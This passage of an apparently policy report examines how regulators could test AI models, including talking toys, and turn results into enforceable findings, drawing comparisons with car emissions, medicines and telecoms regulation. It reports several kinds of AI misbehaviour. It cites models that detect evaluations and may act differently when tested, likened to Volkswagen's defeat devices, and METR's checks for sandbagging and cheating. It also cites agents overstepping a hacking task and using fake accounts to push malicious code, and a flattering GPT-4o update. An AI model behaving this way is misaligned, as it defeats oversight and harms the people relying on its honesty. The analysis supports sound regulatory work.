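Comparing models is also a sensible approach when there is no pass mark. The institutes rarely call a model safe or unsafe, but they can often say that it is worse than others at resisting the same attack. If the AI model in a toy gives unsuitable answers ten times as often as three rival models do, the authority has a good reason to ask the toy company why it chose that model.

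An authority would find it harder to copy the institutes' speed. The British institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days because it already had a network, software and experienced staff. A national authority that opens its first case when a child has been harmed will first have to build or borrow these.

Early access would be even harder for product-safety regulators to replicate. Market surveillance begins when a product goes on sale, while many of the institutes' most useful findings came before release, early enough for developers to fix faults before the public used the model. A toy-safety regulator also has no relationship with OpenAI that would get it a version without safeguards, and no power to demand one.

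The institutes have also never had to decide whether a result was bad enough to take a model off the market. The British institute could report that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest network 12 times out of 12 and leave OpenAI to decide what to do. An authority that orders a recall has to state the limit and explain why the product exceeds it, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

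## Turning test results into an enforceable finding

An authority's case is nearly finished when a laboratory finds that a toy magnet exceeds the published limit, but it has only begun when the finding is that a model gives bad advice in 2% of conversations. The authority still has to explain why 2% is too much, show that the figure applies to the product people are using, and explain why a court should trust the test.

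### Duties without a limit

The AI Act sets no threshold for test scores. Article 55, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Office therefore has to show that a provider did this work badly, and a test result is only part of the evidence.

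Toy authorities are in a slightly better position, because toy law also generally requires that toys not endanger children who use them in a foreseeable way. An authority can apply this requirement without a numerical limit, for example to a toy bear that tells a four-year-old where to find matches. It must still argue that the probability and severity of harm justify a recall, which is easy if the bear does this in one conversation in ten and much harder if it does so in one in 100,000.

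The closest thing to a standard for judging models is the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A provider that signs its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, explain which are acceptable, and compare its models with them before release, allowing a margin for error. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the law.

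However, each provider chooses its own tiers, so two companies could set different limits for help with cyberattacks and both follow the code. The AI Office can check whether a company kept to its own limit, or argue that the limit was unreasonable, but it has no common limit to apply. One of the code's few numbers is its suggestion that 20 working days are enough for most evaluations.

The organisational duties are easier to check, but they still need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's rules on who in a company manages systemic risk, and turns the main rule into a detailed checklist that an official could work through using the company's documents. No checklist of this kind can be used to decide how much help a model can give with making a virus before it is too much.

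A harmonised standard could, but none exists yet for models. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems.

### China's pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets numerical requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and harm to people's physical or mental health. Companies have to build banks of test questions and update them at least once a month.

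| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is in the standard's main text, while the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. For the first test, people check one sample of answers and software checks another.

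A thousand questions are enough to apply the 90% mark fairly reliably. A model that answers 8% of such questions badly would pass about 99% of the time, and one that answers 12% badly about 3% of the time. But the mark is an average, which can hide a serious fault. A bank of 2,000 questions has to include only 20 about harm to physical or mental health, so a model could fail all of them and lose only about 1% of its score.

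The company usually runs the tests itself and repeats them after important updates. Government departments and outside testers can also use the standard as a reference. The standard fixes the size and coverage of the question bank but not the questions, so a company can raise its score by writing easier ones. If one company reports 93% and another 91%, nobody can tell from those scores which model is safer.

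The standard is also recommended rather than compulsory, though companies have good reason to follow it because it supports the registration of AI services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies release models so quickly.

European authorities could use the same approach for talking toys if they kept the question bank themselves and set a separate limit for each type of harm. It would work less well for systemic risks. An average over 1,000 answers is the wrong measure for a model that might help somebody make a toxin, because one useful answer could be enough.

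### What a clean test proves

If a laboratory runs 300 independent conversations with a toy bear and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A bear that fails in 1% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives this approximate upper limit.

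If people use the model behind the bear a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The laboratory would need about three million failure-free trials to show that the rate is below one in a million.

Three million conversations would cost about $520,000 at the roughly 17 cents each that the Kumma comparison would cost. The AI Office could perhaps afford that for an important case. Checking the results would be harder. If a grader model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it would flag 30,000 of them, and one person spending 15 minutes on each would need more than four years to review them.

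A small laboratory can run enough conversations to show that a toy is faulty, but not enough to show that one is safe. If 30 conversations out of 300 go wrong, the true rate probably lies between 7% and 14%, which is precise enough for most decisions. When a company says it has fixed its toy and wants to sell it again, the authority should make the company produce the evidence that it is safe, because the company has far more conversations to draw on.

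OpenAI has used such records to look for rare faults. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), in June 2026 it published a method that used about 1.3 million conversations to simulate a model's deployment and predict its behaviour. The method could estimate rates as low as about one in 200,000 messages, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A regulator could not repeat the exercise without similar records.

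All these calculations assume the trials are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose the 300 conversations come from 30 opening questions, each asked ten times. A model that handles a question well once will probably do so the next nine times, so the repeats add little information. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 conversations are equivalent to only about 55 independent ones, and the laboratory can rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

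The trials also have to resemble real use. Children may talk to a toy bear for an hour and keep changing the subject, while testers are likely to prefer short conversations that are easy to grade. Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for failures on purpose. Three million ordinary conversations might never include an odd prompt that defeats a model's safeguards nearly every time.

### Weak elicitation and changed models

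A clean result may also mean that the testers didn't get the model to do its best. METR checked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

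The AI Office could ask a provider similar questions under Article 91 and fine it for false answers. Some doubt would remain, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

Weak elicitation does not undermine a finding that a model can do something dangerous. If the model breaks into a practice network with a one-line instruction, better instructions would only show that it is more dangerous. The provider is more likely to object that the authority tried too hard, for example by switching off the safeguards and allowing 50 attempts. The authority can answer by reporting its results for the public version separately.

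Models also change after a test. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. It later admitted that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. An authority that tested GPT-4o in those three days would have had accurate results for a version that was no longer available by the time it wrote them up.

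To prevent arguments about what it tested, an authority should record the date, the exact version and the instructions that the toy company gave the model. It could also ask the provider to keep a frozen copy of the model and supply its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A fault that existed on the day of the test may be enough for a fine, but the authority should repeat the main tests shortly before it decides on a recall.

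### Models that recognise a test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and it is hard to find out whether its behaviour has changed. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond their task in some runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve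 malicious code.

Newer models behaved better in the tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training may have made the models safer, or the models may have behaved better because they detected the evaluation. A regulator deciding whether Anthropic had fixed the fault would reach opposite conclusions depending on which explanation it accepted.

In March, METR (2026) warned in a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intended. This is less of a problem for toy authorities, because an inspector can buy a talking bear from a shop and chat with it as a child would, which gives the model few clues that it is being tested.

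Regulators faced the same problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. All three models had official approval based on laboratory tests.

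The road test showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. In September 2015, after American regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models, it admitted that its cars had software to detect when they were on a test stand. It used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

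EU law already banned such "defeat devices", but the official emissions test took place in a laboratory. From September 2017, new types of car also had to pass a test on the road. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later rules reduced this allowance. Since September 2020, every member state has had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered the year before. The Commission can test cars too, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

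AI regulators have no ban on defeat devices and no agreed limit on how far a model's behaviour in use may differ from its behaviour in tests. With such rules, an authority could act when a model behaves much worse on an ordinary account than under official access, even without agreement on how much harm is too much. But blame would be harder to prove than in the Volkswagen case, where engineers wrote the software deliberately, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

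### METR's review of a risk report

Anthropic's risk report contains a long argument that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

In October 2026, METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public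 version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based this "relatively lightweight" review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A regulator could not easily order a model off the market based on this review, because the review's best estimate is that the risk was low. The regulator could much more easily justify an order for better evidence. A company whose models are safe because they are still too weak to do serious harm will need that evidence as soon as the models improve.

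A threshold set in advance doesn't always settle the matter either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. If well-informed evaluators can disagree with a company about its own threshold, a court may struggle to decide who is right.

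### What a provider can contest

Under Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, the rules that entitle toy makers to exact grounds and a chance to respond also apply to model providers, with the necessary changes. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must consider any evidence in the provider's reply to its preliminary findings. According to the preamble of the implementing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, these replies should be succinct. The regulation also sets time limits for imposing and collecting fines, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

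Providers may also challenge the regulation itself. When the Commission consulted on the draft, CCIA Europe (2026) objected that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, so the Commission could not give itself this power over models. It also objected that providers had no right to be heard before such a measure was imposed. The final regulation still allows interim measures, and a company that had to keep a model off the market would have a strong reason to argue in court that the Commission lacks this power.

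A provider has about two months to challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court, whereas a toy company would normally challenge a national recall in its country's courts. The EU's judges examine the evidence but do not rerun the tests. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data, and supports the conclusion.

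Companies have won cases by showing that a regulator's test was flawed. In 2022, the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion competition fine that the European Commission had imposed on Intel in 2009. It did so largely because the Commission had made errors in its economic test of whether Intel's rebates could shut out an equally efficient rival.

In 2018, Dyson persuaded the General Court to annul the EU's energy-label rules for vacuum cleaners because the official test was done with empty dust containers, while the law required tests that reflected actual use. A model provider could make a similar objection if the AI Office tested a model with its filters off and presented the results as what customers experience.

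A court would probably want to know at least the following about a test of a model:

- which version the authority tested, with what settings, and whether the public used the same one
- how the authority chose its questions, and whether it fixed its threshold before it saw the results
- how often the graders were wrong, and whether their mistakes favoured one side
- whether the provider's experts could repeat the test and get a similar result

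Letting the provider's experts repeat the test means showing them the questions, which may make those questions useless for later models. The authority could divide its questions into two sets beforehand, rely on one in court and keep the other secret. It would then lose only half its questions with each case.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on the measure. In competition cases that end in fines, the EU's courts give the company the benefit of the doubt. They accept less certain evidence for precautionary measures to protect health. In *Pfizer* (2002), which concerned an antibiotic in animal feed, the General Court held that the authorities could act before they were certain of the danger, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The same test result for a model might therefore justify a temporary restriction but not a fine.

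### Faulting the assessment instead of the model

The AI Office may be able to avoid much of this difficulty because it does not always have to prove that a model is dangerous. A provider breaches Article 55 if its risk assessment was inadequate, and the Commission can fine it for negligence. If a provider never tested for cyberattacks, or ignored a bad result and released the model, the AI Office could prove the case from the provider's own records with very little new testing.

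METR has shown that careful readers can find faults in the reasoning of a developer's risk report. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a February report by Anthropic on the risk of models automating AI research. The review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR did not need to show that the model was dangerous, because its criticism was of the report's reasoning.

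This is probably the best approach for most fines and orders to improve, but it would not be enough for the strongest measures. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal also has to be proportionate, which is hard to argue if the only proven fault is a badly written report.

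Companies might also get better at writing reports without making their models any safer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to show how this could happen. Their imaginary company decides how much to spend on making its product safer. Its effort, e, follows the formula

e = (F ÷ k) × (H + A),

where F is the size of the penalty, k is the cost of safety work, H is the company's exposure to evidence that it and its customers produce, and A is its exposure to independent audits.

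In an example from Burnat and Davidson, a product has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company does nothing. If there are no independent audits and customers can't easily switch to a rival, the company meets the visible documentation requirement and cuts the chance of harm only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't predict how much audits would reduce real harm. But the mechanism is plausible, because a company that expects officials only to read its documents has less reason to fix faults that the documents don't reveal.

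The AI Office could combine the two approaches by testing specific claims in a provider's own assessment. This takes far fewer trials than showing that a model is safe. Suppose a provider claims that its model gives dangerous advice in at most one in 1,000 conversations of a certain kind, and the Office runs 1,000 such conversations and gets dangerous advice in five. If the claim were true, five or more failures would occur less than 0.4% of the time. The Office could therefore show that the provider's stated rate was wrong without having to decide what rate is acceptable.

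Companies currently give the Office few claims of this kind to test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised statements about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. She also notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so a precise figure for that risk would mean little. For more measurable faults, such as dangerous advice to children, the Office could use its next information requests to ask for the failure rate, the number of trials and the exact version tested.

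## How medicines and telecoms regulators assess complex products

A company can't sell a medicine until it has told the regulator how often the medicine goes wrong and supplied the evidence, so the regulator doesn't have to write and ask. Makers of phones and other radio equipment also need test results before they can sell their products, but a private body or the maker itself usually decides whether the results are good enough. Regulators do little of the testing themselves in either case, even though medicines and phones are far more complicated than magnetic balls.

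| | Medicines, EU | Medicines, US | Radio equipment, US | Radio equipment, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The company | The company | The maker, using an accredited laboratory | The maker |
| Who checks it before sale | Experts from national agencies | The regulator's own staff | A private certification body | Usually nobody outside the company |
| What public laboratories test | Samples, and batches of vaccines and blood products | Samples, and batches of vaccines and blood products | Samples | Samples |
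| Who pays for the assessment | Companies, through fees | Companies and taxpayers | The maker | The maker |

### One application in Europe

Suppose a company has developed a new diabetes tablet and wants to sell it across the EU. It has probably spent years testing the tablet, first on animals and then on people. In the final trials, it gives some patients the tablet and others a placebo or an existing drug, and compares their blood sugar. The company pays for these trials and sends the results to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), along with details of how it makes the tablet and how it will monitor the risks.

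EMA had 1,035 staff in December 2025, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, but national medicines agencies supply most of the assessors. Two members of EMA's committee for human medicines lead the review. Their teams work separately and write separate reports, so one team may catch what the other misses, and further members check the reasoning of both. If the leaders want someone to inspect the factory or a hospital that ran a trial, national inspectors go. EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* gives the timetable:

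1. By day 120, the committee combines the two reports and sends the company a list of questions. The clock then stops, usually for three months, while the company answers.
2. By day 180, the committee sends any remaining questions, and the clock usually stops for another month.
3. By day 210, the committee recommends whether to approve the tablet and for which patients. If members disagree, EMA publishes the dissenters' names and views.

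The European Commission then has 67 days to make the final decision. In 2025 the pauses added up to 159 days on average, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). An application that was paused for 159 days and used all the other time allowed would therefore take 436 days, or a little over 14 months.

A company that disagrees with the committee has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. Two members who didn't lead the first assessment lead the re-examination, and the company can't bring in new evidence. An authority that assessed AI models would need a similar limit on new evidence, because a provider could otherwise answer every criticism with results from a newer version.

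The assessors do not usually rerun the company's analysis. EMA (2022) described the committee's clinical assessment as based mainly on summaries and study reports. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies that supply individual patients' results often send them as PDF listings, which can slow the evaluation. EMA can already request the data in a usable format and has been running a pilot to find out how much it helps.

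On 25 November 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). According to EMA, the reform shortens the assessment from 210 days to 180 and reduces the number of committees for human medicines from five to two. EMA expects the transition to last until 2028, according to its *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

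Company fees pay for nearly all of this. In EMA's *Budget 2026* (2025), fees bring in €563.2 million of the €615.5 million total. Annual fees on human medicines already on the market (€270.8 million) raise more than the fees for applications and other work on human medicines (€200.1 million). EMA passes much of the money on to the national agencies, and under the European Union's fee regulation, every country is meant to receive the same amount for the same type of work.

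National agencies received €234.67 million in 2025. That would pay for about 2,100 specialists at the German regulator's cost of €111,000 each, while the AI Office's safety unit has about 38 people. Even so, assessors are scarce. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* describes a pilot, begun in March 2025, that uses a single lead assessor for simpler applications for biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) to make the best use of the available experts.

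### Raw data and inspections in America

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses medicines with its own staff. Companies must submit each patient's results in a standard electronic format, and the FDA's statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others that the company may have left out.

The case of rosiglitazone, an earlier diabetes drug, shows that individual patients' records can help regulators question a trial's findings, and that disputes over a drug's safety can last for years. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials and found that patients on the drug had about 43% higher odds of a heart attack. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, cited its own large trial, which had found no overall increase in heart disease. An FDA reviewer then examined individual patients' records from that trial and argued that its researchers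 had handled some cases in ways that favoured the drug. In 2010 the EU suspended rosiglitazone and the FDA restricted it. An outside team later re-examined the trial's records and largely confirmed the trial's original result, and in 2013 the FDA decided to lift most of its restrictions.

The experts still disagreed once they had the raw data, but they could argue about particular patients instead of about whom to trust. The AI Office would need the full logs of a provider's tests to examine individual cases in the same way, because a summary reporting a 2% failure rate doesn't show which conversations the provider counted as failures.

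The FDA also sends inspectors to factories and to clinics that ran trials, where they compare the submitted data with patients' original records. It has had trouble keeping enough inspectors. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the FDA had inspected 36% fewer drug factories in the 2023 financial year than in 2019, partly because experienced inspectors were leaving.

A company that applied to the FDA for approval of a drug in the year to September 2026 paid about $4.7 million if its application included new clinical data. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, and taxpayers pay for the rest. Congress introduced the fees in 1992. In return for them, the FDA commits to deadlines that it negotiates with the industry every five years. For most new drugs, it aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review.

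In March 2025 the US health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time jobs, from a workforce of nearly 20,000. The department said it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but the cuts included staff who booked inspectors' travel, and the agency had to call some employees back. The FDA's drug centre also had five heads in 2025, counting acting ones. Reviewers can't make full use of their skills if nobody arranges the inspections and their director changes every few months. The AI Office is similarly exposed, since losing a few engineers who maintain its test systems could delay everyone else's work.

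### What the medicines laboratories add

Europe's official medicines control laboratories (OMCLs) are public laboratories that test medicines independently of pharmaceutical companies. *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use* (Milne, 2025) counts almost 70 of them in more than 40 countries. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, coordinates their work.

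These laboratories check that the diabetes tablet contains the right ingredient in the right amount and otherwise matches the specification that the regulator approved. They do not test whether it lowers blood sugar. They often use the company's own test method. When they do, Milne explains, the company shares its procedures and reference materials, and the laboratories aim to show that they can run the method correctly, not to validate it again.

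The tests cover only a small part of the market. EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines* reports that the laboratories planned to test 38 human medicines with EU-wide approval in 2023, and by the end of the year had found one result outside the approved specification. In a separate programme of about 1,300 tests, mostly on medicines that national agencies had approved, 3.4% had at least one such result. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* says its laboratory can't check every point on every product, so it chooses what to test by risk.

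Regulators check vaccines and blood products much more closely, because living cells and donated blood vary more than chemicals do. An EU country can require an official laboratory to check every batch before the company releases it, and other EU countries must then accept the result. These laboratories evaluated about 11,900 batches in 2023. National AI authorities could save a great deal of work if they adopted the same rule and accepted each other's tests of a particular model version.

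Reviewing the company's evidence is a far larger job than testing the product, as EMA's 2026 budget roughly indicates. The budget sets aside €240.4 million for assessors, inspectors and experts, and €1.3 million for taking and testing samples. The real gap is smaller because countries also spend their own money on laboratories.

Regulators can rely on a review of documents partly because rules govern how companies produce the evidence. A drug company has to register a trial and set out its main measure of success in advance, keep the original records and let inspectors compare them with the results it submits. An AI provider can run a test ten ways and report only one, and nobody outside the company would know. If the AI Office copied the medicines regulators' review without these rules, it would mostly be judging the quality of the providers' write-ups.

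Medicines regulators also keep monitoring products after approval. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* records 553 reports of suspected quality defects that year, of which EMA confirmed 167, leading to recalls of batches of 11 medicines. The EU's database of side effects received about 1.77 million reports, and EMA's safety committee investigated 60 possible new risks. By the end of the year, 26 of these had led to changes in the information for doctors or patients. Such reports are necessary because a trial, like a test of a model, can easily miss a rare harm. There is no comparable system for a talking toy bear, and most parents whose child got a bad answer from one would not know whom to tell.

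### Approving a phone

Before a company can sell a new phone in the United States, an accredited laboratory has to measure the phone's radio signals. One test measures how much energy the user's head would absorb. The laboratory holds the phone against a plastic mould filled with liquid that absorbs radio waves as the body does, and the result must not exceed 1.6 watts per kilogram. The company pays the laboratory for this work, and also pays a private certification body, which reviews the laboratory's report and approves the phone under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator.

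The certification bodies must retest a small share of the products they approve, and the FCC can test products itself at its laboratory in Maryland. In August 2019 the *Chicago Tribune* published tests in which several popular phones exceeded the FCC's limit on radiofrequency exposure. The FCC then tested a range of phones, including some it had bought on the open market, and announced that December that all of them complied. It could do this in four months with a small laboratory because the limit and the measurement method already existed.

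Private testers still need supervision. In May 2025 the FCC voted to bar laboratories and certification bodies that the Chinese government or other "foreign adversaries" own or control. It estimated that laboratories in China had tested about three-quarters of the electronics Americans use.

In the EU, a phone maker that follows the harmonised standards can declare for itself that its phone complies, much as a toy maker can. National regulators check samples later. In 2023 France's radio spectrum agency, ANFR, had 141 phones tested. Apple's iPhone 12 exceeded the limit of 4 watts per kilogram, reaching 5.74 in a test that imitates a phone in the hand or trouser pocket. ANFR ordered Apple to stop selling the phone, which had been on sale for almost three years, and to fix those already in use.

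Apple blamed the test method, saying it did not account for the iPhone 12 using slightly more power when its sensors detected that it was not against a body, for example when it was lying on a table. Apple still changed the software for users in France. Like the Volkswagen engineers, though apparently without meaning to deceive anyone, Apple had made a product whose output depended on what it sensed around it. ANFR could detect this without reading Apple's code because all the phone's software affects the body through one quantity that an instrument can measure, whereas a language model has no such quantity.

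### Inspecting Huawei's software

Telecoms regulators have less experience looking inside software. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has enforced security rules for phone and internet networks since October 2022. It can order an operator to run specific tests, let inspectors in and make staff available for interview. This goes further than Article 92 of the AI Act, which does not mention interviews.

Britain's most thorough inspection of telecoms software involved its security services more than Ofcom. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where staff with British security clearance could examine the source code of its network equipment. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, and from 2014 a board led by the government's cybersecurity agency supervised them.

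In 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment. The centre had told operators about several hundred weaknesses and other problems. One product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions. The inspectors had also struggled for years to show that the code they read matched the software running in the networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software did not reliably produce the same result. The government's experts attributed the flaws to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state.

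The centre produced harsh findings even though Huawei funded it, probably because the government controlled its supervision and its staff's clearances. But even with the source code and years of work, the inspectors could not say that the equipment was secure. In 2020 the government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had just forced the company to change its chip suppliers, and officials doubted that they could assess the new equipment properly. Like the inspectors in Banbury, an authority that inspects a hosted AI model needs to know that the version it examined is the one in use, but it has to trust the provider to run that version on its servers.

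### What telecoms regulators bring to AI work

The telecoms regulators that countries have chosen as AI authorities already know how to sample products, check software security and question large technology companies. Their lawyers are used to defending technical decisions, for example on radio frequencies or network prices. Some, like the Bundesnetzagentur, run their own laboratories. This experience and equipment give them an advantage over a small inspectorate that has only dealt with toys or ladders.

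Telecoms regulators' laboratories measure signals. To assess the AI model in a talking toy bear, these regulators would need model evaluators, child-safety experts and different test tools. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms regulator, needed none of these to ban the Cayla doll. Few of its staff supervise AI, so most of its experience is in other subjects.

The telecoms system also depends on published limits. A private certifier can approve a phone because every certifier applies the same limit of 1.6 watts per kilogram, but a certifier asked to approve a general-purpose model would have to invent its own. Medicines regulators are used to judging products without a single pass mark, which is why most proposals for approving AI models take them as the example.

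### The case for approving models like medicines

In *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, looked at what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, particularly from its oversight of high-risk medical devices. They recommended requiring developers to show, at several points from development to use, that their most advanced models are safe enough. Regulators would examine the critical evidence directly, with help from outside evaluators, and compulsory industry fees would help pay for the work.

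The main attraction of requiring approval is that it moves the burden of proof to the company. Criticism like METR's of Anthropic's risk report would probably not be enough for the AI Office to restrict a model under the AI Act. If the model needed approval, inadequate evidence would be enough reason to refuse it. The company would also bear the cost of showing that a failure is very rare.

Requiring approval before sale can also produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise pay for. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that the FDA's power comes largely from controlling entry to the market, and that the agency used this power to build a field of expertise about drugs. Companies learned to run proper trials because they could not sell drugs without them.

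Regulators could repeat a company's tests more easily for AI models than for medicines. The main trials behind new drugs the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016 had a median cost of about $19 million, so the agency could hardly repeat them. Even the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test costs only a few hundred dollars a run, not counting the cost of building it. An AI authority that adopted the medicines regulators' review process could therefore add much more testing of its own.

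### Objections and replies

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, concludes that FDA-style approval would suit advanced models poorly if governments applied it in a simple way. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms, and responsibility is spread over many companies. The paper does not reject approval altogether, and suggests that better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could make it more workable.

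A general-purpose AI model is hard to define as a product partly because it has no defined use. EMA might approve a tablet for adults with type 2 diabetes after weighing its benefits and risks for those people. A model may help one user with homework and another with a cyberattack, and the victim of the attack gets none of the benefit.

Medicines, however, are not limited to their approved uses. American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, and a study of prescriptions from 2001 found that they did so about a fifth of the time. A regulator could also check an AI model for a few harms that no legitimate use could justify, such as practical help with making a biological weapon, without a complete list of the model's uses. The authorities that oversee finished products could remain responsible for everyday harms, since a finished product such as a toy bear has a defined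 use. This approach works well for the gravest misuse, but it leaves out harms that nobody thought to list.

Critics also object that AI has no agreed endpoint, the measured outcome that decides whether a trial has succeeded. Blood sugar is a standard endpoint for diabetes drugs. Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar, but regulators still spent years arguing about whether it raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2008 the FDA responded by requiring companies developing diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in heart risk before approval, and usually a 30% increase afterwards. The FDA chose these figures because it needed a limit, and the industry then ran trials large enough to meet the requirement.

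An AI regulator could set limits in the same way, for example on how much a model may improve beginners' plans for a dangerous laboratory procedure. But researchers can count heart attacks in trials, whereas a test can only use a stand-in for a biological attack. The objection is therefore serious for catastrophic risks and much weaker for a bear's unsuitable replies, which testers can count directly.

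Speed is the objection that companies would probably press hardest. A review of 14 months, or 13 after the reform, would outlast many of the models under review. Medicines also change after approval, though, and EMA sorts the changes by importance. In 2025 it started work on 8,640 of them:

| Kind of change | Number | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, type IA | 3,831 | Make the change and tell EMA afterwards |
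| Minor, type IB | 3,490 | Tell EMA first and wait briefly for objections |
| Major, type II | 1,284 | Get approval first |
| Extension, such as a new form or strength | 35 | Apply much as for a new medicine |

The FDA also lets makers of medical devices that use AI get certain future changes approved in advance if they describe the changes and how they will test them.

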